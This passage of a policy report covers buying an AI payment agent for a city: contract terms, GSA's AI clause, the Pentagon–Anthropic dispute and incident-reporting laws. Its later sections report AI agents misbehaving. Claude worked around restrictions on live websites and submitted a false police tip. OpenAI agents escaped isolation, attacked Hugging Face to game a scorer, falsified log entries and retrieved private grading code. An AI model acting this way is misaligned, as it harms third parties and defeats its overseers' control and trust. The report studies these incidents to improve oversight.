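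Most of the changes answered objections from sellers. The software industry group BSA argued that companies offering somebody else's model would probably be unable to comply. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the June flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the seller. Nvidia wanted duties to "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely works that way. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warns that a contractor that broke the terms might be liable for triple damages under the False Claims Act, the law against fraudulent bills to the government.

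The political terms changed for a different reason. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", so GSA had to address the subject. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. GSA removed most of it, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people.

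The most worrying term for safety was in the March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It barred an AI system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This could have forced vendors to remove filters and usage rules outside the model, including rules that might stop an agent from paying a suspicious account. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, however, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. Baker Botts therefore went slightly too far in reading the term as a ban on vendors' safety restrictions. PSC welcomed a narrower licence in the June draft.

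### Data and actions

The June draft and the final clause are titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". As the title suggests, the clause is strongest on data, with detailed rules on what counts as government data and on deletion when a contract ends. Zava notes that the deletion duty explicitly covers fine-tuned model weights, indexes and caches as well as files. These rules would protect the city's bank records but would not prevent a double payment.

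Four of the terms deal with what an agent does. The government can test the agent, learn of changes that weaken its safeguards, and suspend it. The contractor must also provide a summary of the agent's intermediate actions, such as the sources it retrieved, with an audit trail. This duty covers only what the system already does and records. If a required feature is missing when the contract begins, the contractor can offer a temporary substitute while it tries to build the feature.

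All four terms help the buyer discover a problem or respond to it, but none restricts the agent's tools, limits its spending, requires a person's approval for a risky step or sets a maximum failure rate. In one year, an agent could pay 46 invoices twice without the contractor breaking any of these terms. The 72-hour notice would not apply, because a double payment does not violate the clause.

The final flowdown rule has a similar weakness. It applies the duties to companies that handle the city's data, such as its invoices. It may not cover a company that writes the agent's payment tool but never sees that data, even though a fault in the tool could send money to the wrong account. Assigning duties based on access to data is sensible for privacy, but a contract for an agent should also cover whoever builds the software through which the agent acts.

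### Other templates

GSA wrote its March draft under memorandum M-25-22, the companion to the federal memorandum on high-impact uses. M-25-22's goals for federal AI contracts are to avoid dependence on one vendor, keep the agency's right to test and monitor a system, and prevent the vendor from training its commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Because these goals apply to federal agencies generally, Bradley (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, predicts similar terms from other agencies. The memorandum gives the city a useful list of subjects to cover, but it leaves most of the wording to each agency.

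The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025, come closer to what the city needs. They developed from terms that Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A lighter version for other systems would suit the payment agent, because paying invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Both versions cover a system's behavior as well as its data. But they leave payment, acceptance and liability to the rest of the contract, so the city would still have to decide who pays when the agent makes a wrong payment.

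IEEE 3119 covers defining the problem, assessing the vendor and its product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. It is mainly useful as a procedure for staff who have never bought AI.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) is more helpful for agents. It is a voluntary government guide for organisations that deploy agents, including agents they have bought. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and access, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. The GSA clause is weakest on these subjects. The guide does not supply contract terms, so a buyer has to turn its advice into enforceable duties for the vendor.

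### Terms for the payment agent

The city's contract could use the following wording, in which "Annex A" lists the agent's tools, logins, spending limits, approval points and number of copies. Only the city can change the annex, and it does so each time it moves the agent to a new stage.

| Subject | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent may do only what Annex A allows, and the software must block everything else. Where Annex A requires approval, a city employee must give it. | If only the contract forbids an action, the agent can still take it. Without the second sentence, another AI agent could give the approval. |
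| Failure ceiling | The agent may make at most 28 wrong payments a year. After six in a calendar month, a clerk must approve every payment until the city accepts the vendor's repair. | The yearly figure comes from the city's tolerance. The monthly one catches a sudden fault. |
| Model changes | The vendor must give 30 days' notice before changing the model, reasoning effort, scaffold or tools, and let the city run both versions. It may make urgent security repairs at once if it tells the city the same day. | The agent's clean record applies only to the old version. |
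| Logs | The city can download a full record of the agent's actions at any time. The vendor must keep a copy for two years. | The city cannot enforce the failure ceiling if the vendor controls the count. |
| Incidents | The vendor must tell the city within 24 hours when it learns of a wrong payment, an action outside Annex A or a break-in. This includes incidents at other customers that could affect the city. | The bank may be able to recall a payment for only a few days, and a thief can reuse a trick on every customer. |
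| Suspension | The city may stop the agent at any time without giving a reason. Fees stop the same day. | The agent could take 2,000 actions a day while the two sides argued about whether it was faulty. |
| Liability | The vendor must repay money lost through actions outside Annex A or through wrong payments above the yearly ceiling, up to $1 million a year. The city bears the loss from payments that its staff approved, unless the agent gave them false information. | Each side pays for the failures it is better able to prevent. |

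The monthly trigger has to allow for chance. An agent that makes 20 wrong payments a year averages fewer than two a month, but will make three or more in nearly one month in four. A trigger of three would therefore repeatedly send a good agent back to full approval. A trigger of six would do so in fewer than 1 percent of months, and a fault that raised the error rate tenfold would still normally reach it within eight working days. When clerks move to checking a random tenth of payments, they will see fewer of the mistakes, so the trigger should fall to two.

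Thirty days' notice gives the city enough time to replay the archive through a new version and then watch it on live invoices for a few weeks. It isn't enough time to show from live work alone that the new version meets its limit, which would take 27 working days of clean invoices. Vendors can sometimes give more notice. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which Zava counts as 61 days' notice. A vendor that passed this on within five business days would leave its customers 54 days. OpenAI planned to close its evaluation tool on the same day, so a buyer that relied on that tool would also have needed a new way to run its tests.

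The log should record what the agent did, even if it also contains the agent's explanations. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a method for auditing agents' reasoning, starts from growing evidence that an agent's written reasoning often justifies a conclusion after the fact rather than producing it. An agent might write that it had checked a supplier's bank details when the action log shows that it never opened the supplier's record. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source finance group, includes a basic level of logging that lets a reviewer reconstruct what happened without knowing why. The GSA clause similarly describes its summaries of intermediate actions as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

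Liability is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. Software companies commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the vendor charges $120,000 a year, that would leave the city to bear $880,000 of a $1 million loss. The agent's daily cap of $400,000 helps to justify the proposed limit of $1 million. If a fault used the whole cap on two days before the clerks' checks caught it, the loss would be $800,000, which the proposed limit would cover.

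The city can also learn something from how the vendor responds to the yearly ceiling. If the agent makes 20 wrong payments a year on average, it will exceed 28 in only about one year in 30, and the vendor's repayments will average less than $500 a year. If the true average is 46, the upper bound in the vendor's note, repayments will average about $90,000 a year. A vendor that believes its estimate can therefore accept the term at little expected cost. If it refuses or asks for a much higher fee, it may expect more failures than it stated in its note. A small vendor may also refuse because it can't afford the rare large claim, so the city should ask whether insurance would cover it.

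Two general terms protect the others. The contract should override the vendor's online terms, as GSA's clause does, because otherwise an employee who clicks "accept" after an update could weaken the city's rights. It should also require the vendor to include the terms about change notice, incidents and logs in its contracts with every supplier whose software the agent needs in order to act. If a large model developer refuses to sign anything for one city, the vendor should list the terms it couldn't pass on so that the city can decide whether to accept the risk. A small city may have to compromise on other terms too, since it lacks GSA's buying power. It should give up money before log access or the right to suspend, because without them it may not notice that the other terms have failed.

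### Planning the exit

A right to leave the contract is of little use if the city can't afford to leave. If the agent stopped tomorrow, clerks would have to process 200 invoices a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 33 hours a day, the work of between four and five full-time clerks. If the city needed 42 working days to install a replacement and paid $40 an hour, the extra work would cost about $56,000. Under GSA's cap, a contractor with a $120,000 order would owe no more than $30,000, even if decommissioning costs included those wages, and it would owe that only if it were at fault. The city should therefore budget for an exit itself and keep enough trained clerks to start one.

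The contract should let the city take its records with it when it changes vendors. The March draft set out this duty in detail, requiring tools to export all government data in open formats, with enough structure for another system to rebuild the data. For the payment agent, the city would need to take the supplier records, the full action log, the approval history and any instructions it wrote for the agent. The city should keep its test invoices and their correct answers outside the vendor's system from the start, because it will use them to judge the next bidder.

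When the contract ends, the city should first cancel the agent's logins and pending payments, then export the records and check that they open in another system. The vendor should delete its copies only after that check, and confirm in writing what it deleted, including any model it fine-tuned on the city's invoices. The duty to keep logs for two years needs an exception for this deletion, because the vendor can't both keep the logs and delete them. But if an investigation into a diverted payment is still open, the vendor should keep the relevant logs until it ends.

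## Whether buyers' requirements make products safer

The city's contract is meant to protect the city. Some advocates of procurement standards hope that one large buyer's requirement can also make a product safer for everyone who uses it. The history of cars and buildings gives this idea some support. There is hardly any evidence yet for AI, and in the best-known dispute between a government and an AI developer, the government was the buyer and wanted fewer limits on use.

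### How a requirement spreads

Suppose the city insists that its payment agent compare every invoice with those already paid. Writing and testing the code costs the vendor $60,000, once. If the vendor gives the feature to all of its 200 customers, the cost is $300 each. The vendor will do so without charging the others if:

yearly running cost per customer × other customers < yearly cost of keeping a second version

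If the check costs $20 a year per customer to run, extending it to the other 199 customers costs about $4,000 a year. Maintaining a second version of the software, with its own tests and updates, might cost $30,000 a year, so the vendor gives everyone the check. Buyers then start to expect it from other vendors, and a regulator who wants to make it compulsory can point to a working product.

A safeguard that uses staff time spreads less easily to other customers. If the city wanted the vendor's employees to review the agent's log every day, at $5,000 a year per customer, extending the service to the vendor's other customers would cost almost $1 million a year, so only the city would get it.

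A second version of a software product is also cheap to make. An AI vendor may only need to change a setting to remove a safeguard, whereas a carmaker needs different parts to build a car without airbags. Anthropic already supplies US national security agencies with separate models, Claude Gov, whose safeguards and usage rules differ from those of its commercial models. A safeguard that a government requires could therefore appear only in the government's version, especially if other customers find that it slows the agent down.

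The vendor also has to want the contract enough to do the work. The city pays $120,000 a year. If a fifth of that is profit, the vendor needs two and a half years to recover the $60,000 cost from the city alone. It would need only three months if ten such cities had the same requirement, but it might refuse them all if each required something different.

The buyer must also be able to check the requirement, because otherwise a careless vendor can claim to have a safeguard that a careful vendor paid for. A buyer can check whether a system makes "at most 28 wrong payments a year", but not whether it has "robust safety". Finally, the buyer needs other vendors to turn to, and the vendor must not have plenty of better customers, because a developer whose model is in high demand can ignore a buyer such as a city.

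### Cars and green buildings

In 1964 Congress ordered GSA, the agency that later wrote the AI clause, to set safety standards for the passenger vehicles the government bought. GSA's first list came out in 1965 and applied to 1967 models. It covered 17 features, including padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering columns and brakes that still worked after a partial failure.

Carmakers made several of these features standard on ordinary 1966 models, although the federal government probably bought less than 1 percent of new cars. In September 1966 Congress authorised safety standards for all new cars. It told officials to base the first ones on existing standards, and GSA's list was an obvious source.

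This sequence fits the theory well, but carmakers were under other pressure too. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965, senators were holding hearings on car safety, and the industry could see that regulation was likely. The purchasing standard may have mattered most as a draft for the law that followed.

In the mid-1980s, the US General Services Administration (GSA) ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with an airbag for the driver. General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1970s and then stopped. GSA's order gave Ford a guaranteed first sale, and Ford later offered the airbag to the public. But in July 1984 the Department of Transportation had required automatic crash protection in a growing share of new cars from the 1987 model year, unless enough states made seat belts compulsory. Carmakers could comply with airbags or automatic belts. The rule also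 gave Ford a reason to learn how to make airbags, so it is hard to say how much GSA's order added.

The fleet could show whether the airbags worked in everyday driving, but it was too small to show that they saved lives. At the national death rate of the time, only about one person a year would have died in 5,000 ordinary cars.

Better evidence comes from a study of green buildings. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether private developers in California cities made more use of LEED, the US Green Building Council's green building standard, after those cities required their own new buildings to be green.

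A city with a green council probably also has green developers, who might have adopted LEED anyway. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel matched cities that had a policy with similar cities that did not, and followed them over time. They also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that influences whether a city adopts a policy but affects private building only through that policy. They found that the policies increased private use of LEED and led local suppliers to invest in green building expertise.

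This is stronger evidence than either car example because it has a comparison group, but it measures the spread of a standard rather than energy saved. The result also depends on how the comparison cities were chosen, and it would be misleading if the instrument influenced private builders directly.

Simcoe and Toffel's explanation for the result may matter more for AI than the result itself. They think government purchasing can help most when several groups have to invest at once. An architect has little reason to learn LEED before developers want it, and developers hesitate while few architects know it. A city that orders a green building gives both a reason to start. AI testing has a similar problem, since evaluators need customers before they hire and vendors can't buy evaluations that nobody offers. If many cities required an outside test of payment agents, they might create a market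 for them. But LEED already existed when the cities adopted it, while buyers of AI agents have no equally settled standard to name in a contract.

### Federal agencies as AI buyers

The US government ought to be in a strong position to set requirements for the AI it buys. Its agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration, covering 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025.

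GAO found that agencies often lacked the means to set a good requirement or enforce it. It chose its cases for variety, so its findings may not hold for federal purchases in general. It did not measure whether any contract term made a system safer.

| System | Problem with the purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, which finds possible military targets in images | The early contracts had no well-defined requirements | Officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, and are adding performance measures to later contracts |
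| A tool from FEMA, the disaster agency, for drafting local hazard plans | To save time, FEMA used an existing contract that limited the AI terms it could add | FEMA could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award |
| FEMA's tool for assessing damage from aerial images | Officials did not record that the model confused types of dwelling | FEMA renewed the service for a year, and other staff using the contract might not learn of the weakness |
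| A Veterans Affairs tool for spotting suicide risk in survey answers | The department dropped it in January 2023 without recording why | Its other suicide prevention projects could not learn from the failure |

Officials at all four agencies and at the Commerce Department said they struggled to find technical experts, secure rights to data, buy quickly enough, define requirements, test systems and predict costs. Staff at NIST said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about a dozen models in that time, so a requirement written around one model would be out of date before the contract was awarded.

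Some agencies protected their bargaining position. The Army refused an offer of targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and began looking for cheaper terms. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to a larger contract. The city's trial on old invoices serves the same purpose at a much smaller scale.

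GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its staff to record lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and send them to a shared collection that GSA manages. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. This step is sensible and takes little effort, since officials told GAO that they each had to work out how to buy AI on their own. But shared lessons will not give vendors a single requirement to build for unless the agencies also agree on what to ask for.

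The Pentagon has shown that a large buyer can standardise its requests. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that an October memo gave its buyers templates for choosing documentation requirements, writing solicitations and drafting contracts. The templates are meant to enforce the administration's "unbiased AI principles", which concern truthfulness and political neutrality. Buyers could use similar templates to ask every bidder for its number of failures and attempts.

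### Sellers' objections

GSA's AI clause comes closest to a common federal requirement, and its June draft drew more than 75 comments. Will describes a disagreement about who should be responsible when one company makes a model and another sells it. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how those models behave. Nvidia objected to placing the duties on the publisher of an open model, who may never see government data.

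Both companies have a point, but somebody has to be responsible for the product, and a buyer who holds neither responsible bears the whole risk. The seller may be unable to change the model, but it can choose a different one, restrict the agent's tools or put a check on its payments, and it is reasonable to hold the seller responsible for those choices. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, objected more narrowly that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or force a developer to disclose the model's intermediate steps.

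Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to impose it across the government and that its terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. Other companies warned that they might seek federal work outside GSA's contracts. A buyer's requirement has little effect if sellers can reach the same customers by another route.

The final clause is the main evidence of GSA's response. It partly addresses Nvidia's and Palantir's complaints by tying duties to the handling of government data, but it keeps the duty to summarise an agent's intermediate actions.

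Cost is a particular problem for small suppliers because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever the company's size. A $60,000 evaluation would take half the yearly fee of a vendor whose only customer is the city, but only about 0.1 percent of revenue for a vendor with $50 million in revenue. A strict requirement can therefore drive out small vendors and leave the buyer with fewer alternatives, which weakens its position at the next tender. The city can spare small bidders some of this cost by running the trial itself, so that they have to supply only the agent.

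### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Buyers can also press for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in a dispute with Anthropic. The main public account of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

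In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon made a formal determination on 3 March.

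Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also believed that limiting surveillance to "lawful" uses would not protect Americans enough, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

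The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could not sensibly depend on such a call during an operation. Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war, and cited the company's public criticism as a reason to distrust it.

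Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated dealings with the company. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. Michael had also emailed Anthropic the day after the formal determination, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

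By then the government was arguing instead that Anthropic could secretly poison future versions of Claude. This worry has some basis, since black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors. But it applies to any developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, citing an active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September the court ruled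 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that it was the Secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of new technology.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling does not lift the exclusion under the 2018 law.

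Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Anthropic was willing to lose the agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, so this ordinary power of a customer did not sway it. The label gave the government leverage beyond that of a customer. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value.

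The effects also spread beyond the military, as procurement theory predicts. One of Anthropic's partners switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. These customers were reacting to the risk of dealing with a company the government had punished. Other developers could reasonably conclude that defending usage limits is expensive.

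How much protection the two limits provided is less clear. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon to comply. The limits gave officials a written reason to refuse a prohibited use, but they were much weaker than a technical block.

The city could accidentally make the same demand on a smaller scale, because its contract overrides the vendor's online terms, which may include the model developer's limits on surveillance or other harmful uses. The contract should keep those limits in force because they protect people outside the negotiation.

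## Reporting incidents and suspending a system

The contract lets the city stop the agent at any time and download the log, and it entitles the city to be told about faults within 24 hours. These rights save money only if someone notices a fault early and staff already know how to respond.

### From first warning to return to service

Suppose the vendor installs an update and the agent starts making two wrongful payments a day. The city's response has seven steps.

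| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | A clerk, a supplier, the bank or the vendor | Finds a payment that doesn't match its invoice |
| 2. Stop | Anyone in the finance office | Cancels the agent's login and its pending payments |
| 3. Preserve the logs | The city's IT staff | Copy the log, the invoices and the settings before anyone changes the software |
| 4. Notify | The finance office | Calls the bank, then the vendor, the affected suppliers and the auditor |
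| 5. Find the cause | The vendor, with a city employee watching | Runs the same invoices through the old and new versions |
| 6. Correct | The vendor and the city | The vendor repairs the agent; the city recovers money and checks every payment since the update |
| 7. Decide on return | The finance director, after hearing the auditor | Sets the stage at which the agent restarts |

The clerk shouldn't wait for an explanation before stopping the agent. Processing the invoices by hand costs about $1,300 a day in staff time, while a wrongful payment costs $5,000. Stopping the agent is therefore cheaper whenever it is probably making more than one wrongful payment every four working days. At its expected rate of 20 a year, it makes one every 12 or 13 working days. The city can afford some false alarms, since each costs about $1,300 if the staff resolve it within a day.

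The city should first call the bank, which may still be able to recall the payment. The logs should then be copied before any repair, because an update can overwrite the evidence.

To find the cause, the vendor should change one thing at a time. If the old version handles the disputed invoices correctly and the new one doesn't, the update probably caused the errors. If both fail, the cause may be something else, such as a supplier's new invoice format.

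Two wrongful payments among 200 invoices is a rate of 1 percent. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean invoices after the repair would show only that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing that the agent is back within the city's limit of 28 wrongful payments a year takes 27 working days without an error. It should therefore restart in shadow mode and then run with a clerk releasing its payments, as after any model update. The vendor earns no fees until the agent returns, so the vendor shouldn't decide when that happens.

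### Stop, roll back or suspend

A stop control cuts off the agent's ability to act. A clerk can use it within seconds and without the vendor's help, but invoices pile up while the agent is stopped, and stopping it doesn't recover payments already made.

A model rollback replaces the new model with the previous one, so the agent can keep working. Usually only the vendor can do this, and only while the model's developer still offers the old version. A rollback does not change the scaffold or permissions, so if the vendor's update also gave the agent a new payment tool, restoring the old model may not remove the fault.

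Suspending a contract legally ends the city's duty to use and pay for the service, but it doesn't cancel the agent's login. Until the city also does that, the agent can still pay invoices. Stopping the agent without suspending the contract is a less expensive mistake, though the city may keep paying fees.

The city can also reduce the agent's permissions without stopping it. If the agent makes errors only with resent invoices, clerks can handle those while it continues with the rest. This is sensible once the staff understand the fault. Until then, a full stop is safer, because the first wrong payments a clerk finds may not be typical of the others.

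### The cost of finding out late

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a Business Times report covered the city's reaction. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

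Anthropic described the impact of these actions as minimal, which seems fair for a tip that nobody followed up. But a more believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and the police could not have known to distrust it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those where nothing went wrong. This is reasonable when the same kind of failure has appeared in several places.

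For the payment agent, the loss grows with every day of delay. The table assumes two wrongful payments a day, at $5,000 each.

| How the city finds out | Working days | Wrongful payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks check every payment and act at six errors | 3 | 6 | $30,000 |
| Clerks check a random tenth and act at two errors | About 10 | About 20 | About $100,000 |
| Someone reconciles the accounts once a month | Up to 21 | Up to 42 | Up to $210,000 |
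| Nobody notices for as long as it takes an outsider to complain | 60 | 120 | $600,000 |

After three days, the loss is a fifth of the city's yearly tolerance, and the bank may still be able to recall some of the money. After 60 days, the loss is four times the yearly tolerance. Most of the difference comes from how the city checks payments, which it decided long before the incident.

### What the law counts as an incident

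Frontier AI laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the term four meanings:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage).
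3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the law from the Illinois General Assembly use the same four-part definition. (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York a threshold of 100 people, but the bill's text says more than 50.)

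The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to this list.

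| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
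| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the three states, every frontier developer has to report, but only large ones face these penalties. The EU's fine is for breaching the Act, not the voluntary Code. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is about $300 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than $1 million. The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, and the start date of that rule depends on the Commission's proposed postponement.

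In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This closes a loophole in California's rule, under which a developer might claim that it hadn't yet "discovered" an incident it was still investigating. But in all three states, the period begins only after the developer notices something. A developer that takes 60 days to notice an incident can still report on time as late as day 75 in California and day 63 in New York. New York's three-day deadline brings the report forward by 12 days compared with California's 15-day deadline, but noticing the incident on day three would bring it forward by 57 days under either law.

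Other developers and customers may learn little from these reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. Each state will instead publish a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. But a yearly summary is too slow to warn a city about a method that thieves are already using.

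None of these laws requires the city's vendor to report a wrongful payment. A federal agency could rely on the notice periods in GSA's clause, but the city can rely only on its own contract.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of these definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated without permission and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

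The agents began exchanging messages on the evening of 8 July and began targeting Hugging Face on 11 July. Anyone who noticed the messages on the first night would have had two days to stop the runs. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim.

The attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. A week later, according to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The end of a run is therefore weak evidence that an incident is over. Before returning a system to service, staff should look for anything earlier agents left behind, such as files or working credentials.

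METR's investigation provides unusually good evidence about an AI incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges considering that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

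METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it assessed, always on a small scale. An organisation should therefore keep the log out of the agent's reach and, when handling an incident, compare it with outside records such as bank statements.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. If that were the whole cause, the obvious fix would be to secure the solutions. METR's later account suggests checking for impossible tasks and fixing the isolation between agents. In the same article, METR urges companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The explanation for this incident changed within about a month,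 which is a good reason to involve independent researchers.

### Why California's law reportedly didn't apply

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that the state said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold.

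The first three parts of the definition clearly don't fit, because nobody has reported an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth comes closer, because agents falsified some of their own records in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and a developer could argue that a scorer isn't one of its "controls or monitoring". Somebody would also have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An official could reasonably have decided either way, but if 700 agents attacking another company without permission don't qualify, the fourth part, the only one meant to give early warning, will rarely do so.

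An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack. A California State Senate press release described the bill as requiring reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury, and a California Legislature bill analysis confirms that they limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. The narrower definition spares developers from reporting every minor laboratory failure, but it also excludes near misses, which are often the least harmful warnings available.

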